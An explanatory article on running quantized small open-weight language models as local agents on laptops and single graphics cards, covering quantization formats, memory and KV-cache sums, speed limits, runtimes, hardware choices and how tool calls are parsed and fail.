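# Quantized small models as local agents on laptops and single graphics cards

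## What a local agent is

A local agent is a program that lets a language model use tools, for example to read files, run commands or edit code, while the model runs on the user's own machine instead of a company's servers. People usually build one from free parts. They download a quantized version of an open-weight model. Open-weight means that anyone can copy and run the model's parameters, and quantized means that each parameter is stored in fewer bits, so the model takes less memory. An inference runtime such as llama.cpp, Ollama or LM Studio loads the model and generates its output. A harness sends prompts to the model, runs the tool calls in its output and returns the results.

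### One run, and the terms it needs

In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes trying such a model two days after its release. He loaded a 17-gigabyte file of Qwen 3.8 27B, from Alibaba's Qwen laboratory, on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory and on an NVIDIA DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work. For the agent test, he ran the model on the Spark in LM Studio. He chose Pi as the harness because its built-in instructions are short, and he started it in the source folder of Datasette, a database tool he maintains.

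His first request was "how does auth work?", meaning authentication. The agent opened several files, reasoning in between, and wrote an explanation that he judged "very solid". He then wanted to publish the record of that session, which Pi had saved in a format meant for programs, so he pointed the agent at the file and asked for Python code to turn it into a readable document. The agent wrote and tested the code, and he used it to publish the transcript.

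The "27B" in the model's name means it has 27 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. In a 17-gigabyte file, each parameter takes up about five bits, compared with 16 in most models as developers release them. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. It writes one token at a time, so speed is usually measured in tokens per second.

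Willison got 15 to 30 tokens per second from Qwen 3.8 27B, compared with 74 and 184 for two of OpenAI's hosted models. He called that "not terrible". The bigger problem was how much reasoning the model wrote before it answered. It defaults to the highest of its three reasoning effort settings. His standard test, a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, took 21 minutes and used 22,276 tokens for reasoning and 3,223 for the drawing. With reasoning off, it took a little over two minutes, but the bicycle was misshapen. He also attributed some of the slowness to the model's dense design, which uses all its parameters for every token and so places heavy demands on a machine's memory.

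The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take into account at once. In an agent, it holds the harness's instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request, the files opened so far and the model's own writing, including its reasoning. LM Studio set it to 8,192 tokens by default, and Qwen used them up reasoning about trivial requests until Willison raised the limit to the model's maximum of 262,144, which few people have enough memory to use. Böckeler (2026), in *Viability of local models for coding*, ran agents on two laptops with 48 and 64 gigabytes of memory and found that 32,000 tokens were sometimes enough for a small job, but that 64,000 made a better default.

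### The loop

A language model only produces text, so another program has to act on that text to open a file or read a clock. Willison (2025), in *Trying out Qwen3 Coder Flash using LM Studio and Open WebUI*, printed the messages exchanged in a simple example. He gave an earlier Qwen model two tools, one that returns the time and one that returns his command-line program's version number, and asked it to tell the time and then show the version.

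The harness sent the model this request and the names and descriptions of both tools. The model answered with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments. This call named the tool for the time and had no arguments. The harness recognised the call, ran the function and added the result, a timestamp with its time zone, to the context. A call to the other tool returned "0.26". Once the context held both results, the model wrote an ordinary answer, and the loop ended because that answer contained no tool call. The question about Datasette took more rounds of the same loop. The harness added each file's text to the context, and the model used it to choose the next step.

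Only the harness can act on the machine, and the user can decide what the harness is allowed to do. In *Running local models is good now*, Boykis runs every Pi session inside a Docker container, a sealed-off environment, so that the agent can't wipe files on her disk. She lets it use a command shell but not run Python or browse the web.

The model and the harness are also separate products. A runtime such as LM Studio accepts requests at a web address on the user's own machine, in the same format as a hosted service, so switching a harness to a local model mostly means changing the address. Böckeler notes that this works even for Claude Code, the coding agent that Anthropic makes for its hosted models. Ollama's *inkling-2-mini* page lists one-line commands that start Claude Code or any of three other harnesses with a model on the user's Mac. Claude Code looks much the same whether the model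 runs in an Anthropic data centre or from a 20-gigabyte file on the user's laptop.

### Small, quantized, open-weight, local

Willison's model was small, quantized, open-weight and local. People often use one of these words to imply the others, but each has a separate meaning. "Small" refers to the number of parameters in a model, and "quantized" to the number of bits used to store each one. A model is open-weight if anyone may download its parameters, and local if it runs on the user's own machine.

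"Small" is a loose term. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) presented a model with 594 billion parameters, which is small only relative to larger models. When the company announced the model on 5 November, it offered access only through its own platform, so users could not run the model locally. The company planned to release the weights a week later, but even then the model would be too large for an ordinary laptop.

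An open-weight model running on rented servers is not a local agent, because another company owns the machine and can switch it off, even though the developer of the weights may see nothing of what the user does. Most people who use the largest open models pay someone to run them. The parameters of a 700-billion-parameter model fill 350 gigabytes even at four bits each, and hardly anyone has that much memory at home. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), for instance, introduces an open model of about a trillion parameters and offers a one-click way to run a smaller sibling on hosted machines.

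A 4-billion-parameter model running at full precision on a laptop is the reverse case, because it is small, open-weight and local but not quantized. At 16 bits per parameter it needs about 8 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have available. If it fails at a task, rounded parameters can't be the cause. Experiments on local agents depend on this distinction between size and quantization, because most people who run a small model also run a quantized one and can't tell from their own experience which caused a failure.

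An agent that calls a hosted search service is still local if its model runs on the user's machine, but it is no longer offline. Using search this way is normal because small models store fewer facts. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes how its laptop model uses search and tools to make up for limited knowledge. The search company receives each query and can log or refuse it. The files and reasoning behind the query stay on the user's machine unless the model copies part of them into the query.

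The last case is a home server that strangers can reach. LM Studio has a "Serve on Local Network" switch, and a careless owner can go further and expose a server to the whole internet. The model is then local for its owner and remote for everyone else who sends it prompts, with no company in between. Whether a model is local depends on where the user is relative to the machine running it, so it can't be determined by inspecting the model file.

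### Why people run agents locally

Confidentiality is the reason for running a model locally that leaves users the least choice. Hutson's *Nature* article, *Forget ChatGPT*, quotes a user, Kal'tsit, who says that sending personal data to a commercial service could break data-protection rules and that an audit could then turn "pretty nasty". Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, notes that rules for legal, medical and public-sector work often forbid sending documents to an outside service at all. An office under such rules has to decide whether any model that runs on its premises is good enough, even if a hosted model is better.

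Prejzner adds machines with an unreliable connection or, deliberately, none. For example, researchers at Thinking Machines Lab took a MacBook Pro with 48 gigabytes of memory on a flight, put it in airplane mode and had Inkling 2 Mini build a playable flight simulator in a few minutes. That was a developer's demonstration of its own product, but Willison also reports that Qwen 3.8 27B, running offline on his laptop, built him a small web tool for drawing labelled boxes on photographs.

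Running a model locally can also save money. Couch (2025), in *Local models are not there (yet)*, writes that a coding agent on a hosted model can easily cost a hundred dollars in a working week, or about five thousand a year. Ellis (2026), the founder of a small software business, reports in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* that his RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation graphics card, paid for itself within two or three months. He still doesn't trust the model to work unsupervised. The quick payback also depends on heavy use, since the purchase price is the same however much the card is used.

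The remaining reason is control. A model file on a disk stays the same until its owner replaces it, whereas a company can change or retire a hosted model on its own schedule. Boykis likes that she can watch the tokens go in and out, rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context), swap one quantization for another and take the harness apart. Buckenham points out that the owner of a local model can also retrain it to behave differently, which puts users on an equal footing with the people who made it. The main worry in *Pushing Local Models With Focus And Polish* (2026) is that ordinary programmers might end up unable to experiment. The article also complains that getting a local model to work in a coding agent is still much harder than it should be.

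These people mostly give their agents small tasks. In *Experiences with local models for coding*, Böckeler (2026) describes using hers for short scripts, new entries on her website and small, well-defined changes to existing code, though a colleague of hers does almost all his programming with a local Qwen model on a 48-gigabyte MacBook. Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, had used a local model almost daily for six weeks for "small mundane tasks" in maintaining his project, according to a comment of his that Willison (2026) reposted in June. Boykis had hers split a single long script into modules and write tests.

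### From mid-2025 to December 2026

None of this was common eighteen months earlier. At the end of July 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, the model in the example with the clock. It is a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion parameters, but it uses only about 3 billion of them for each token (hence "A3B", for 3 billion active), which makes it much faster than a dense model of the same size. Willison ran it on a Mac with 64 gigabytes of memory and got his two tool calls, but his more complicated tools failed, and he couldn't work out whether the model, LM Studio or his own code was at fault.

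Days later OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of which fits on a laptop. Boykis says her own view changed with gpt-oss, the first local model whose answers she didn't feel she had to keep checking against a hosted model. But she was asking it questions and had not yet used it as an agent. In December 2025 Couch still thought that models that run on a laptop were not capable enough to drive a coding agent.

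That changed in the spring of 2026. On 2 April, Google DeepMind released Gemma 4 in four sizes, the larger two being a dense model with 31 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion (Willison, *23 posts tagged “lm-studio”*). Qwen3.6 followed later that month in two variants. The mixture-of-experts model, 35B-A3B, is faster than the dense 27B model but weaker (Migdał, 2026, *Qwen 3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development*). By June, Boykis was running coding agents on Gemma 4 and wrote that even her simple tasks had been impossible for local models six months before.

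Qwen 3.8 27B came out on 14 August. In November Microsoft offered coding agents that use it through Foundry Local, its software for running models on a developer's own hardware (Meswani, *Bring Agentic Coding On-Device with Foundry Local*, 2026). Inkling 2 Mini, released on 20 November, has 26.4 billion parameters and takes up about 20 gigabytes. Thinking Machines Lab trained most of the model's weights in a 4-bit format from the start, so users don't have to compress it themselves. On 4 December Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, which TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes as a model for local deployment. It again has 3 billion active parameters, and its licence allows free commercial use, according to Yicai's *千问大模型正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026).

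The models stayed about the same size over that period. The Qwen model that had trouble using Willison's more complicated tools in July 2025 had 30.5 billion parameters, slightly more than the one that navigated Datasette a year later. Local agents became practical mainly because developers got better performance from models of a size that already fitted on a good laptop.

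## How quantization fits a model onto a laptop or one graphics card

Qwen 3.8 27B has to be quantized to fit on a laptop. At 16 bits each, its parameters take up about 54 gigabytes, and even an RTX 5090, NVIDIA's top gaming card, has only 32 gigabytes of memory. Quantization rounds the parameters so that they take fewer bits, which shrinks them to about 17 gigabytes. It also makes the model write faster, because writing speed on a home machine depends mainly on how many bytes the processor has to fetch from memory for each token.

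### Rounding eight weights

Most of a model's parameters are weights, the numbers it multiplies its inputs by. Block quantization splits the weights into short blocks and stores each weight as a small whole number. It also stores one scale per block, the factor that turns the block's whole numbers back into approximate weights. The table shows a block of eight made-up weights, first with 4 bits per whole number and then with 2.

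| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.12 | −0.53 | 0.31 | 0.07 | −0.70 | 0.44 | −0.18 | 0.26 |
| 4-bit whole number (scale 0.10) | 1 | −5 | 3 | 1 | −7 | 4 | −2 | 3 |
| Restored weight | 0.10 | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.70 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| Error | −0.02 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| 2-bit whole number (scale 0.70) | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
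| Restored weight | 0 | −0.70 | 0 | 0 | −0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Error | −0.12 | −0.17 | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.18 | −0.26 |

Four bits can represent 16 whole numbers, and a simple scheme uses the 15 from −7 to 7. The weight furthest from zero is −0.70, so the scale is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10. Dividing a weight of 0.44 by the scale gives 4.4, which rounds to 4. When the model runs, the runtime multiplies 4 by 0.10 and gets 0.40, which is 0.04 too low. The average error over the eight weights is 0.024, about 7% of the average size of a weight.

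With 2 bits, the same scheme has only the values −1, 0 and 1, and the scale grows to 0.70. Five of the eight weights round to zero. The average error is 0.171, seven times as large as before and about half the average size of a weight.

That scheme leaves one of the four possible 2-bit values unused. A better one stores the block's lowest weight along with the scale and spaces four values evenly from the lowest weight to the highest, here −0.70, −0.32, 0.06 and 0.44. This halves the average error, to 0.086. Many real formats store such an offset, often called a "zero point".

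Scales and offsets take up memory too. A block of eight 4-bit weights with a 16-bit scale takes 48 bits, or 6 bits per weight, so real formats use longer blocks. Mirai Labs' *Mirai's Qwen3.6-27B Medium Quantization* has blocks of 64 weights, each with a 16-bit scale and a 4-bit zero point, or 4.3 bits per weight.

In a long block, one extreme weight makes all the others less precise. If the −0.70 in the table were −2.80, the 4-bit scale would rise to 0.40 and the other seven weights would all round to −1, 0 or 1. Mirai Labs reduces this problem by first applying a Hadamard transform, a reversible mixing step that spreads extreme values across their neighbours.

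### Formats and methods

Most people who run models on a laptop download GGUF files, the format that llama.cpp reads. The K in a name such as Q4_K_M refers to a family of block formats called k-quants. In Q4_K, 32 weights share a scale and a minimum, and eight such blocks form a larger block of 256. The scales and minimums are 6-bit whole numbers, and each larger block has two 16-bit factors for scaling them back to their original range. This takes 4.5 bits per weight. The M stands for "medium" and means that some sensitive parts of the model get more bits, which raises the average to about 4.9.

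Some uploaders also run sample text through the model to find which weights affect its output most, then choose the rounding that keeps those weights most accurate. *Qwen3.6 27B i1 GGUF* includes files made this way. The smallest, labeled "for the desperate", is 7.2 gigabytes.

Two papers established the use of sample text for this purpose. GPTQ (Elias Frantar and colleagues, 2022) rounds a layer's weights in sequence. After each step it adjusts the remaining weights to cancel as much of the change in the layer's output as possible. AWQ (Ji Lin and colleagues, 2023) finds the weights that multiply the largest inputs. It scales those weights up before rounding and scales their inputs down to match, so the rounding error on them is relatively smaller.

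For *Qwen3.8 27B AWQ*, mattbucci included video among the calibration samples because the weights that handle time in a video would otherwise drift. The file stores most weights as 4-bit integers but keeps the image encoder, the output layer and a few small control values at 16 bits.

Floating-point formats space their values unevenly. The 4-bit version can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives, so its steps are finer near zero, where most weights lie. An 8-bit version has many more steps and takes twice the memory. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format adds a scale for every 16 values. According to *Qwen3.6 27B NVFP4 GGUF*, llama.cpp can calculate directly in NVFP4 on RTX 50-series cards, but on older cards the format is no faster than k-quants.

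All of these methods can start from a finished model. In quantization-aware training, developers include the rounding in training so that the model learns weights that still work after rounding. Mirai Labs does a shorter version of this by training the 4-bit copy to reproduce the original model's output. Inkling 2 Mini goes furthest, with most of its weights in 4-bit from the start of training.

Ternary models allow each weight only three values, −1, 0 and 1, as in the 2-bit rows of the table. Rounding a finished model that coarsely would badly damage it, so developers normally train the model to work with these values. In theory, each weight needs only 1.58 bits. Bartlett (2026), in *Your GPU Is Mostly Waiting*, tested a ternary model with 27 billion parameters whose file used about 2 bits per weight and took up 7.2 gigabytes.

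### The memory sum

To estimate the memory that a model's weights need, multiply the number of parameters by the bits per parameter and divide by eight, since a byte has eight bits:

- At 16 bits: 27 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 gigabytes.
- At Q4_K_M: 27 billion × 4.9 ÷ 8 = about 16.5 gigabytes.

Real files come close to this estimate. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, gives 55.6 gigabytes for the original Qwen 3.6 27B and 16.8 gigabytes for the Q4_K_M file he ran. The original is larger than the estimate partly because it includes an image encoder, which llama.cpp users download separately. Q4_K_M files of the same model also differ a little between uploaders; AlexAtomic's, in *qwen36 27b GGUF*, is 16.5 gigabytes.

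The next table lists AlexAtomic's files and the two extremes of the small files in *Qwen3.6 27B i1 GGUF*. The descriptions are the uploaders' opinions.

| File type | Size (GB) | Average bits per parameter | Uploader's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 28.6 | 8.5 | "Effectively lossless" |
| Q6_K | 22.1 | 6.5 | "Near lossless" |
| Q5_K_M | 19.2 | 5.7 | "Higher quality, low loss" |
| Q4_K_M | 16.5 | 4.9 | "Recommended default" |
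| Q3_K_M | 13.3 | 3.9 | "Low quality but usable" |
| IQ2_XS | 9.2 | 2.7 | none |
| IQ1_S | 7.2 | 2.1 | "for the desperate" |

The "1-bit" file at the bottom averages more than 2 bits per parameter because parts of the model keep higher precision. Microsoft mixed precisions in a similar way to fit a much larger model, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, on PCs with 128 gigabytes of memory. This cut the model from 276 gigabytes to 53, or from 16 bits per parameter to about 3 (Vijayan, 2026, *Advancing the Quality-Efficiency Frontier for Coding AI on Windows PCs*).

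### The KV cache

The weights are only part of what has to fit. In a full-attention layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token it reads, a key and a value. To write a new token, it compares a third list, the query, with the keys of all the earlier tokens and mixes their values according to how well they match. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the runtime stores them in the KV cache instead of computing them again. The size of the cache in bytes is:

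2 × full-attention layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. A head is one of several attention units that run in parallel in a layer, and the head size is how many numbers are in each of its lists.

Qwen's model card for Qwen 3.8 27B gives all the inputs. The model has 64 layers, but only one in four uses full attention, which makes 16. Each of those has 4 key-value heads of size 256. With 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes, every token adds

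2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes.

A context of 65,536 tokens therefore needs 4.3 gigabytes. The maximum of 262,144 tokens needs 17.2, about as much as the quantized weights.

Of the model's 64 layers, 48 use linear attention, which, according to *Qwen3.8 27B*, keeps a record of fixed size however long the context gets. The key-value cache would be four times as large if those layers used full attention like the other 16. The 24 query heads also share 4 key-value heads, which makes the cache a sixth of the size it would be if each query head had its own.

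### Filling a 24-gigabyte card

Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* cautions against simply comparing the size of a model file with the memory on a card, since the card also needs room for a useful amount of context. The table adds up the memory Qwen 3.8 27B needs with 65,536 tokens of context. The figures for the runtime and the screen are rough allowances.

| Use of memory (GB) | 16-bit cache | 8-bit cache |
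|---|---|---|
| Weights at Q4_K_M | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| KV cache, 65,536 tokens | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Runtime's working memory | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Screen and other programs | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 23.3 | 21.3 |
| Left over from 24 | 0.7 | 2.7 |

The runtime can quantize the cache in blocks, like the weights. An 8-bit cache takes 8.5 bits per number including its scales, which saves 2 gigabytes here. The card could then hold about 140,000 tokens, compared with about 76,000 at 16 bits. Rounding the cache may worsen the model's work over a long context.

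Hessling measured a similar set-up on an RTX 5090. A 19-gigabyte file of Qwen 3.6 27B with 65,536 tokens of 8-bit cache took up 22.1 gigabytes of memory. The file and cache account for 21.3 of that, so allowing 1 gigabyte for the runtime is about right.

Meswani gives the context limits for Foundry Local as 64,000 tokens on a 24-gigabyte card and the full 262,000 on a card with 32 gigabytes or more. Foundry Local's 4-bit version of Qwen 3.8 27B takes about 18 gigabytes. The full context fits on a 32-gigabyte card only if the cache is also quantized, because the weights and a 16-bit cache would together need 35 gigabytes.

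### What limits the speed of writing

A dense model has to read all of its weights from memory to write a single token. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes that the processor can fetch per second, therefore sets an upper limit:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The RTX 5090 can read about 1,800 gigabytes per second from memory, so a model with 17 gigabytes of weights can generate at most 106 tokens per second on it. On a DGX Spark, which has four times as much memory but reads only 273 gigabytes per second, the limit is 16 tokens per second.

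A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so only those active parameters have to be read from memory. With 3 billion active parameters at about 4.9 bits each, that is 1.8 gigabytes per token, which raises the speed limits to about 1,000 tokens per second on the RTX 5090 and 150 on the DGX Spark. The whole model still has to fit in memory, because the next token may need different experts.

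Measured speeds are lower than the calculated limits. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) reports tests by the review site StorageReview on several small desktop machines. Ivanov's *Does the code compile?* (2026) tests five models on a machine with the DGX Spark's GB10 chip, and The AI Bench ran other models on an RTX 5090. The table compares these results, and those of Bartlett and Hessling, with those limits.

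| Hardware | Model | Read per token (GB) | Limit (tokens/s) | Measured (tokens/s) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | Qwen 3.6 27B, dense | 19 | 95 | 55 | Hessling |
| RTX 3090 | Qwen 3.5 27B, dense | 17 | 55 | 44 | Bartlett |
| Intel Arc Pro B70 | Qwen 3.8 27B, dense | 17 | 36 | 20 | Voltgrid News |
| DGX Spark chip | Qwen 3.8 27B, dense | 17 | 16 | 11 | Voltgrid News |
| RTX 5090 | Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 1.8 | 1,000 | 194 | The AI Bench |
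| DGX Spark chip | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B-A3B | 1.8 | 150 | 86 | Ivanov |

The dense models reach between 55% and 80% of the limit, close enough for the formula to be useful when choosing hardware. It explains why the RTX 3090, a card from 2020, generates text four times as fast as the DGX Spark's newer chip. The formula is much less accurate for the mixture-of-experts model on the RTX 5090. That card reads 1.8 gigabytes in about a millisecond, but each token took five milliseconds, so most of the time must have gone to other work, such as selecting experts and starting many small calculations.

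### When the model doesn't fit

A runtime can also leave some of a model's layers in the computer's ordinary memory. The processor computes those layers, or the graphics card fetches them when it needs them. This lets a model run on a card too small to hold it, but ordinary memory is much slower. A typical desktop with DDR5-5200 memory can read about 83 gigabytes per second, less than a tenth of the 936 an RTX 3090 can read from its own memory.

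Suppose 4 of a dense model's 17 gigabytes stay in ordinary memory. The card takes 14 milliseconds to read the 13 gigabytes it holds, and the desktop takes 48 milliseconds to read the other 4 gigabytes. The limit falls from 55 to 16 tokens per second, although three-quarters of the model is still on the card.

Mixture-of-experts models slow down less when some of their weights are in ordinary memory. Even if all 1.8 gigabytes read for each token came from there, the limit would be 46 tokens per second. A common arrangement keeps the parts that every token uses on the card and moves only the experts to ordinary memory. Someone with a small card and plenty of ordinary memory will therefore often do better with a 35B-A3B model than with a smaller dense one.

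Laptops and small desktops with unified memory, including Apple's and the DGX Spark, avoid the split because the processor and graphics chip share one pool. The operating system also uses some of that pool. Microsoft's *Qwen3.8-27B on a Lenovo laptop* (2026) describes a 64-gigabyte machine that sets aside half its memory for graphics, an amount the owner can change in NVIDIA's settings.

### Several tokens from one read

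Ivanov measured 31 tokens per second for Qwen 3.8 27B on the GB10 chip, about twice the calculated limit. The model must have produced more than one token per read of its weights, presumably through speculative decoding, in which a small, fast predictor guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The check requires about as much memory traffic as generating a single token. Bartlett explains that if the first two of four guesses are right, the model gets three tokens from one read, because the check also produces the token after them. The large model rejects wrong guesses, so the predictor doesn't change the text.

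Some models have the predictor built in, which is called multi-token prediction. On Bartlett's RTX 3090, it raised Qwen 3.6 27B from 38 tokens per second to between 61 and 64. DFlash, which NVIDIA describes as an open-source helper model, drafts a block of tokens at once. In Bartlett's test, it raised Qwen 3.5 27B from about 34 tokens per second to between 83 and 93. Foundry Local uses a successor, DFlash2.

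The gain from speculative decoding depends on how predictable the text is. In *Qwen3.5 27B optimisation thread starting at 30+ t/s TP=1*, a discussion on NVIDIA's forum, a user got 65 tokens per second for code but 36 for a maths answer. Speculative decoding helps most where memory is slowest. Sleeping Robots' *BeeLlama.cpp DFlash on Strix Halo* reports that an 8-bit Gemma 4 31B, a 33-gigabyte file, generated 6 tokens per second on an AMD chip with unified memory, and 12 to 16 with DFlash. A poor predictor can also slow a model down. Bartlett notes that this happened when someone paired a small draft model with a 27B one.

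Microsoft combined low-bit weights with speculative decoding for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. Vijayan reports that the model ran at a median of 51 tokens per second on RTX Spark, NVIDIA's chip for Windows laptops and small desktops, with 120,000 tokens already in the context. In *Qwen3-Coder 30B on a Surface Laptop Ultra*, Wiggers (2026) got 91 tokens per second from a model with 3 billion active parameters on the same family of chips, but without a long context.

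### Why agents need fast reading

A model processes a prompt much faster than it generates an answer. Bartlett's RTX 3090 processed a 4,100-token prompt at 1,540 tokens per second but generated 44 tokens per second. During prompt processing, the card fetches each weight once and applies it to hundreds of tokens at a time, so calculation speed is the limit. In a short chat, the wait before the answer is hardly noticeable.

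Agents process far more tokens than they generate because the harness sends the model the whole context again at each step, with the latest tool result at the end. The Lenovo laptop in Microsoft's article ran OpenCode, a coding harness, to review open-source projects. In the first 33 minutes, the harness made 45 requests totaling 2.3 million input tokens, and the model generated 38,000 tokens, an average of about 51,000 input tokens and 840 output tokens per request.

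An RTX 3090 reads 1,540 tokens per second, so reading 51,000 tokens takes 33 seconds, and doing so 45 times would take 25 minutes. Prefix caching avoids most of this work. If a new request begins with the same text as the last one, the runtime keeps the KV cache for that text and reads only what follows. On the laptop, 92% of the input came from this cache, which would cut the 25 minutes to 2. The median wait for a first token was two to three seconds while the conversation stayed cached.

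A change near the start of the context undoes the saving, because the runtime must reread everything after it. For example, a harness that puts the current time at the top of its instructions would force a full read on every step. Qwen 3.8 keeps its earlier reasoning in the context by default, and Qwen lists better use of the cache as one benefit. Deleting old reasoning would save space but change the text that the cache depends on.

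Speed also falls as the context grows, because the model has to go through more of the KV cache for each token. The AI Bench tested an older Qwen model with 3 billion active parameters on an RTX 5090. With a 147,000-token context, the model read 666 tokens per second and wrote 52, while a similar model with a 4,000-token context read 6,958 and wrote 194. At 666 tokens per second, reading the full context for the first time takes almost four minutes. Speeds measured on short prompts can therefore be misleading for agents.

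### The runtimes

llama.cpp is the program behind much of this. It loads GGUF files, runs on ordinary processors and on most makers' graphics chips, and can divide a model between the two. Willison started Qwen 3.6 27B with a single command that downloaded the Q4_K_M file, set the context to 65,536 tokens and launched llama.cpp's server, and he got about 26 tokens per second. Version 1.0 appeared on 13 November 2026. The website homebrewserver.club found that Qwen 3.5 27B with multi-token prediction ran about 55% faster than on a build from five days earlier. Bartlett repeated the test and confirmed the speed, but found that the change of version wasn't the cause.

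Ollama and LM Studio make the same engine easier to use. Ollama downloads and starts a model with a short command and picks most of the settings. LM Studio is a desktop application with a model catalogue, a chat window and controls for settings such as context length. It can also use MLX, Apple's library for running and training models on Mac chips, which uses its own model files.

vLLM is for serving many requests at once on graphics cards. It combines them into batches, so that one read of the weights produces a token for each user. StorageReview's tests, which used llama.cpp's server, show how much batching can help. The DGX Spark's chip wrote 11 tokens per second for one request and 35 in total for eight, although each of the eight users then got only about 4. Qwen recommends vLLM or a similar engine, SGLang, for heavy use.

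*How Caktus Runs and Uses Local Models* (McNulty and Copeland, 2026) describes a consultancy that uses vLLM to serve two open-weight models to its staff from a workstation with two graphics cards. vLLM can also benefit a single user, and it ran on the Lenovo laptop.

Foundry Local is meant for developers building a local model into their applications, according to Microsoft's *Foundry Local is now Generally Available* (2026). It uses ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's engine for running many kinds of machine-learning model, instead of llama.cpp. Users can connect Qwen 3.8 27B to GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant.

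### What to buy

For a dense 27B model at 4 bits, a 24-gigabyte card is about the minimum for agent work. A 16-gigabyte card needs a 3-bit file, a smaller model, or a mixture-of-experts model stored partly in ordinary memory. For a laptop with unified memory, Microsoft's article recommends 64 gigabytes over 32, since its version of the weights takes up 19 gigabytes and Windows also uses some memory. A machine with 128 gigabytes can hold larger models. Ivanov's machine ran gpt-oss-120b, a 65-gigabyte file, at 39 tokens per second. This was faster than it ran the dense Qwen model, because gpt-oss-120b is a mixture-of-experts model.

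More memory doesn't make a given model generate text faster. Corsair's FlexPrime V20C ($3,999.99), which uses the Intel card in the table above, was the fastest for one user of the four machines under $6,000 in StorageReview's tests. That card launched at $949, so someone who already owns a suitable desktop can spend much less. Demand from AI data centres made memory chips scarce in 2026 and pushed up computer prices, which makes the larger configurations harder to justify.

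## How a model's text becomes a tool call, and where this fails on local machines

When Böckeler tries a new local model, she first checks that it fits in memory and answers at a reasonable speed, then has it read and change some files to see whether it can handle tool calls. Failed calls were common in her tests. The model can cause these failures, but so can the software that carries its calls to the harness.

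### One call, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent for the weather in Tokyo, and the harness offers one tool, `get_weather`. The harness sends the runtime the user's message and a description of the tool in JSON, a common format for structured data. The description contains the tool's name, its purpose and a schema that lists its arguments, their types and which are required. This schema has one required argument, `location`, which must be text.

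A model takes a single run of text as input, so the runtime converts the request into one using the chat template, a short script that comes with the model. The template formats the instructions, the tool description and the conversation as in the model's training data, with special markers between the parts. The last marker starts the model's turn.

The model then writes the call, and each family of models has its own syntax for it. Here is the same call from Gemma 4 and from Qwen3, without the special markers:

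```
Gemma 4:  call:get_weather{location:Tokyo}
Qwen3:    {"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"location": "Tokyo"}}
```

Qwen3 and Gemma 4 both put one marker before a tool call and another after it. Qwen3 writes ordinary JSON between them, while Gemma 4 uses a different format, with a special marker in place of the quotation marks JSON would put around a string such as "Tokyo". The format can differ even between related models. NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing (Dynamo)* lists a tag-based syntax for Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-Coder.

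Next, a parser in the runtime looks for the markers, extracts the name and the arguments, and puts them in a separate field of the runtime's reply. That field has the same format for every model, so the harness doesn't need separate code for each model family's syntax. The harness should still check the name and arguments before it runs anything, as Google advises in its guide to tool calls with Gemma 4. After the tool runs, the template writes the result into the prompt for the model's next turn.

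If the runtime has no parser for the model's syntax, the call stays in the reply as ordinary text and the harness doesn't run it. Wilson (2026), in *Your model isn’t bad at tool calling. Your serving stack is*, describes voice agents that read their calls aloud, starting with "call colon finish underscore conversation". Models that reason before they answer need a second parser to separate the reasoning from the call.

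### Five kinds of failure

The examples in this table assume a harness with two tools, `read_file` and `edit_file`. The first takes one argument, `path`.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Malformed syntax | The model writes `{"name": "read_file", "arguments": {"path": "notes.txt"` and leaves out the closing braces. |
| A tool that does not exist (tool-name hallucination) | The model calls `open_file`. |
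| Wrong arguments | The model calls `read_file` with `filename` instead of `path`, or with the path of the wrong file. |
| A needless call, or a missing one | The model reads a file in reply to "Hello", or describes an edit without making it. |
| Ignoring the result | `read_file` returns "file not found", and the model summarises the file anyway. |

A model can also choose a real tool that doesn't suit the step, which amounts to one needless call and one missing call.

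Docker's *Which local model should I use for tool calling?* describes several of these failures in a shopping assistant that ran on two models with about 8 billion parameters each. The models called tools in reply to "Hi there!", tried to remove items from an empty cart, left out product names and often failed to respond to what a tool returned.

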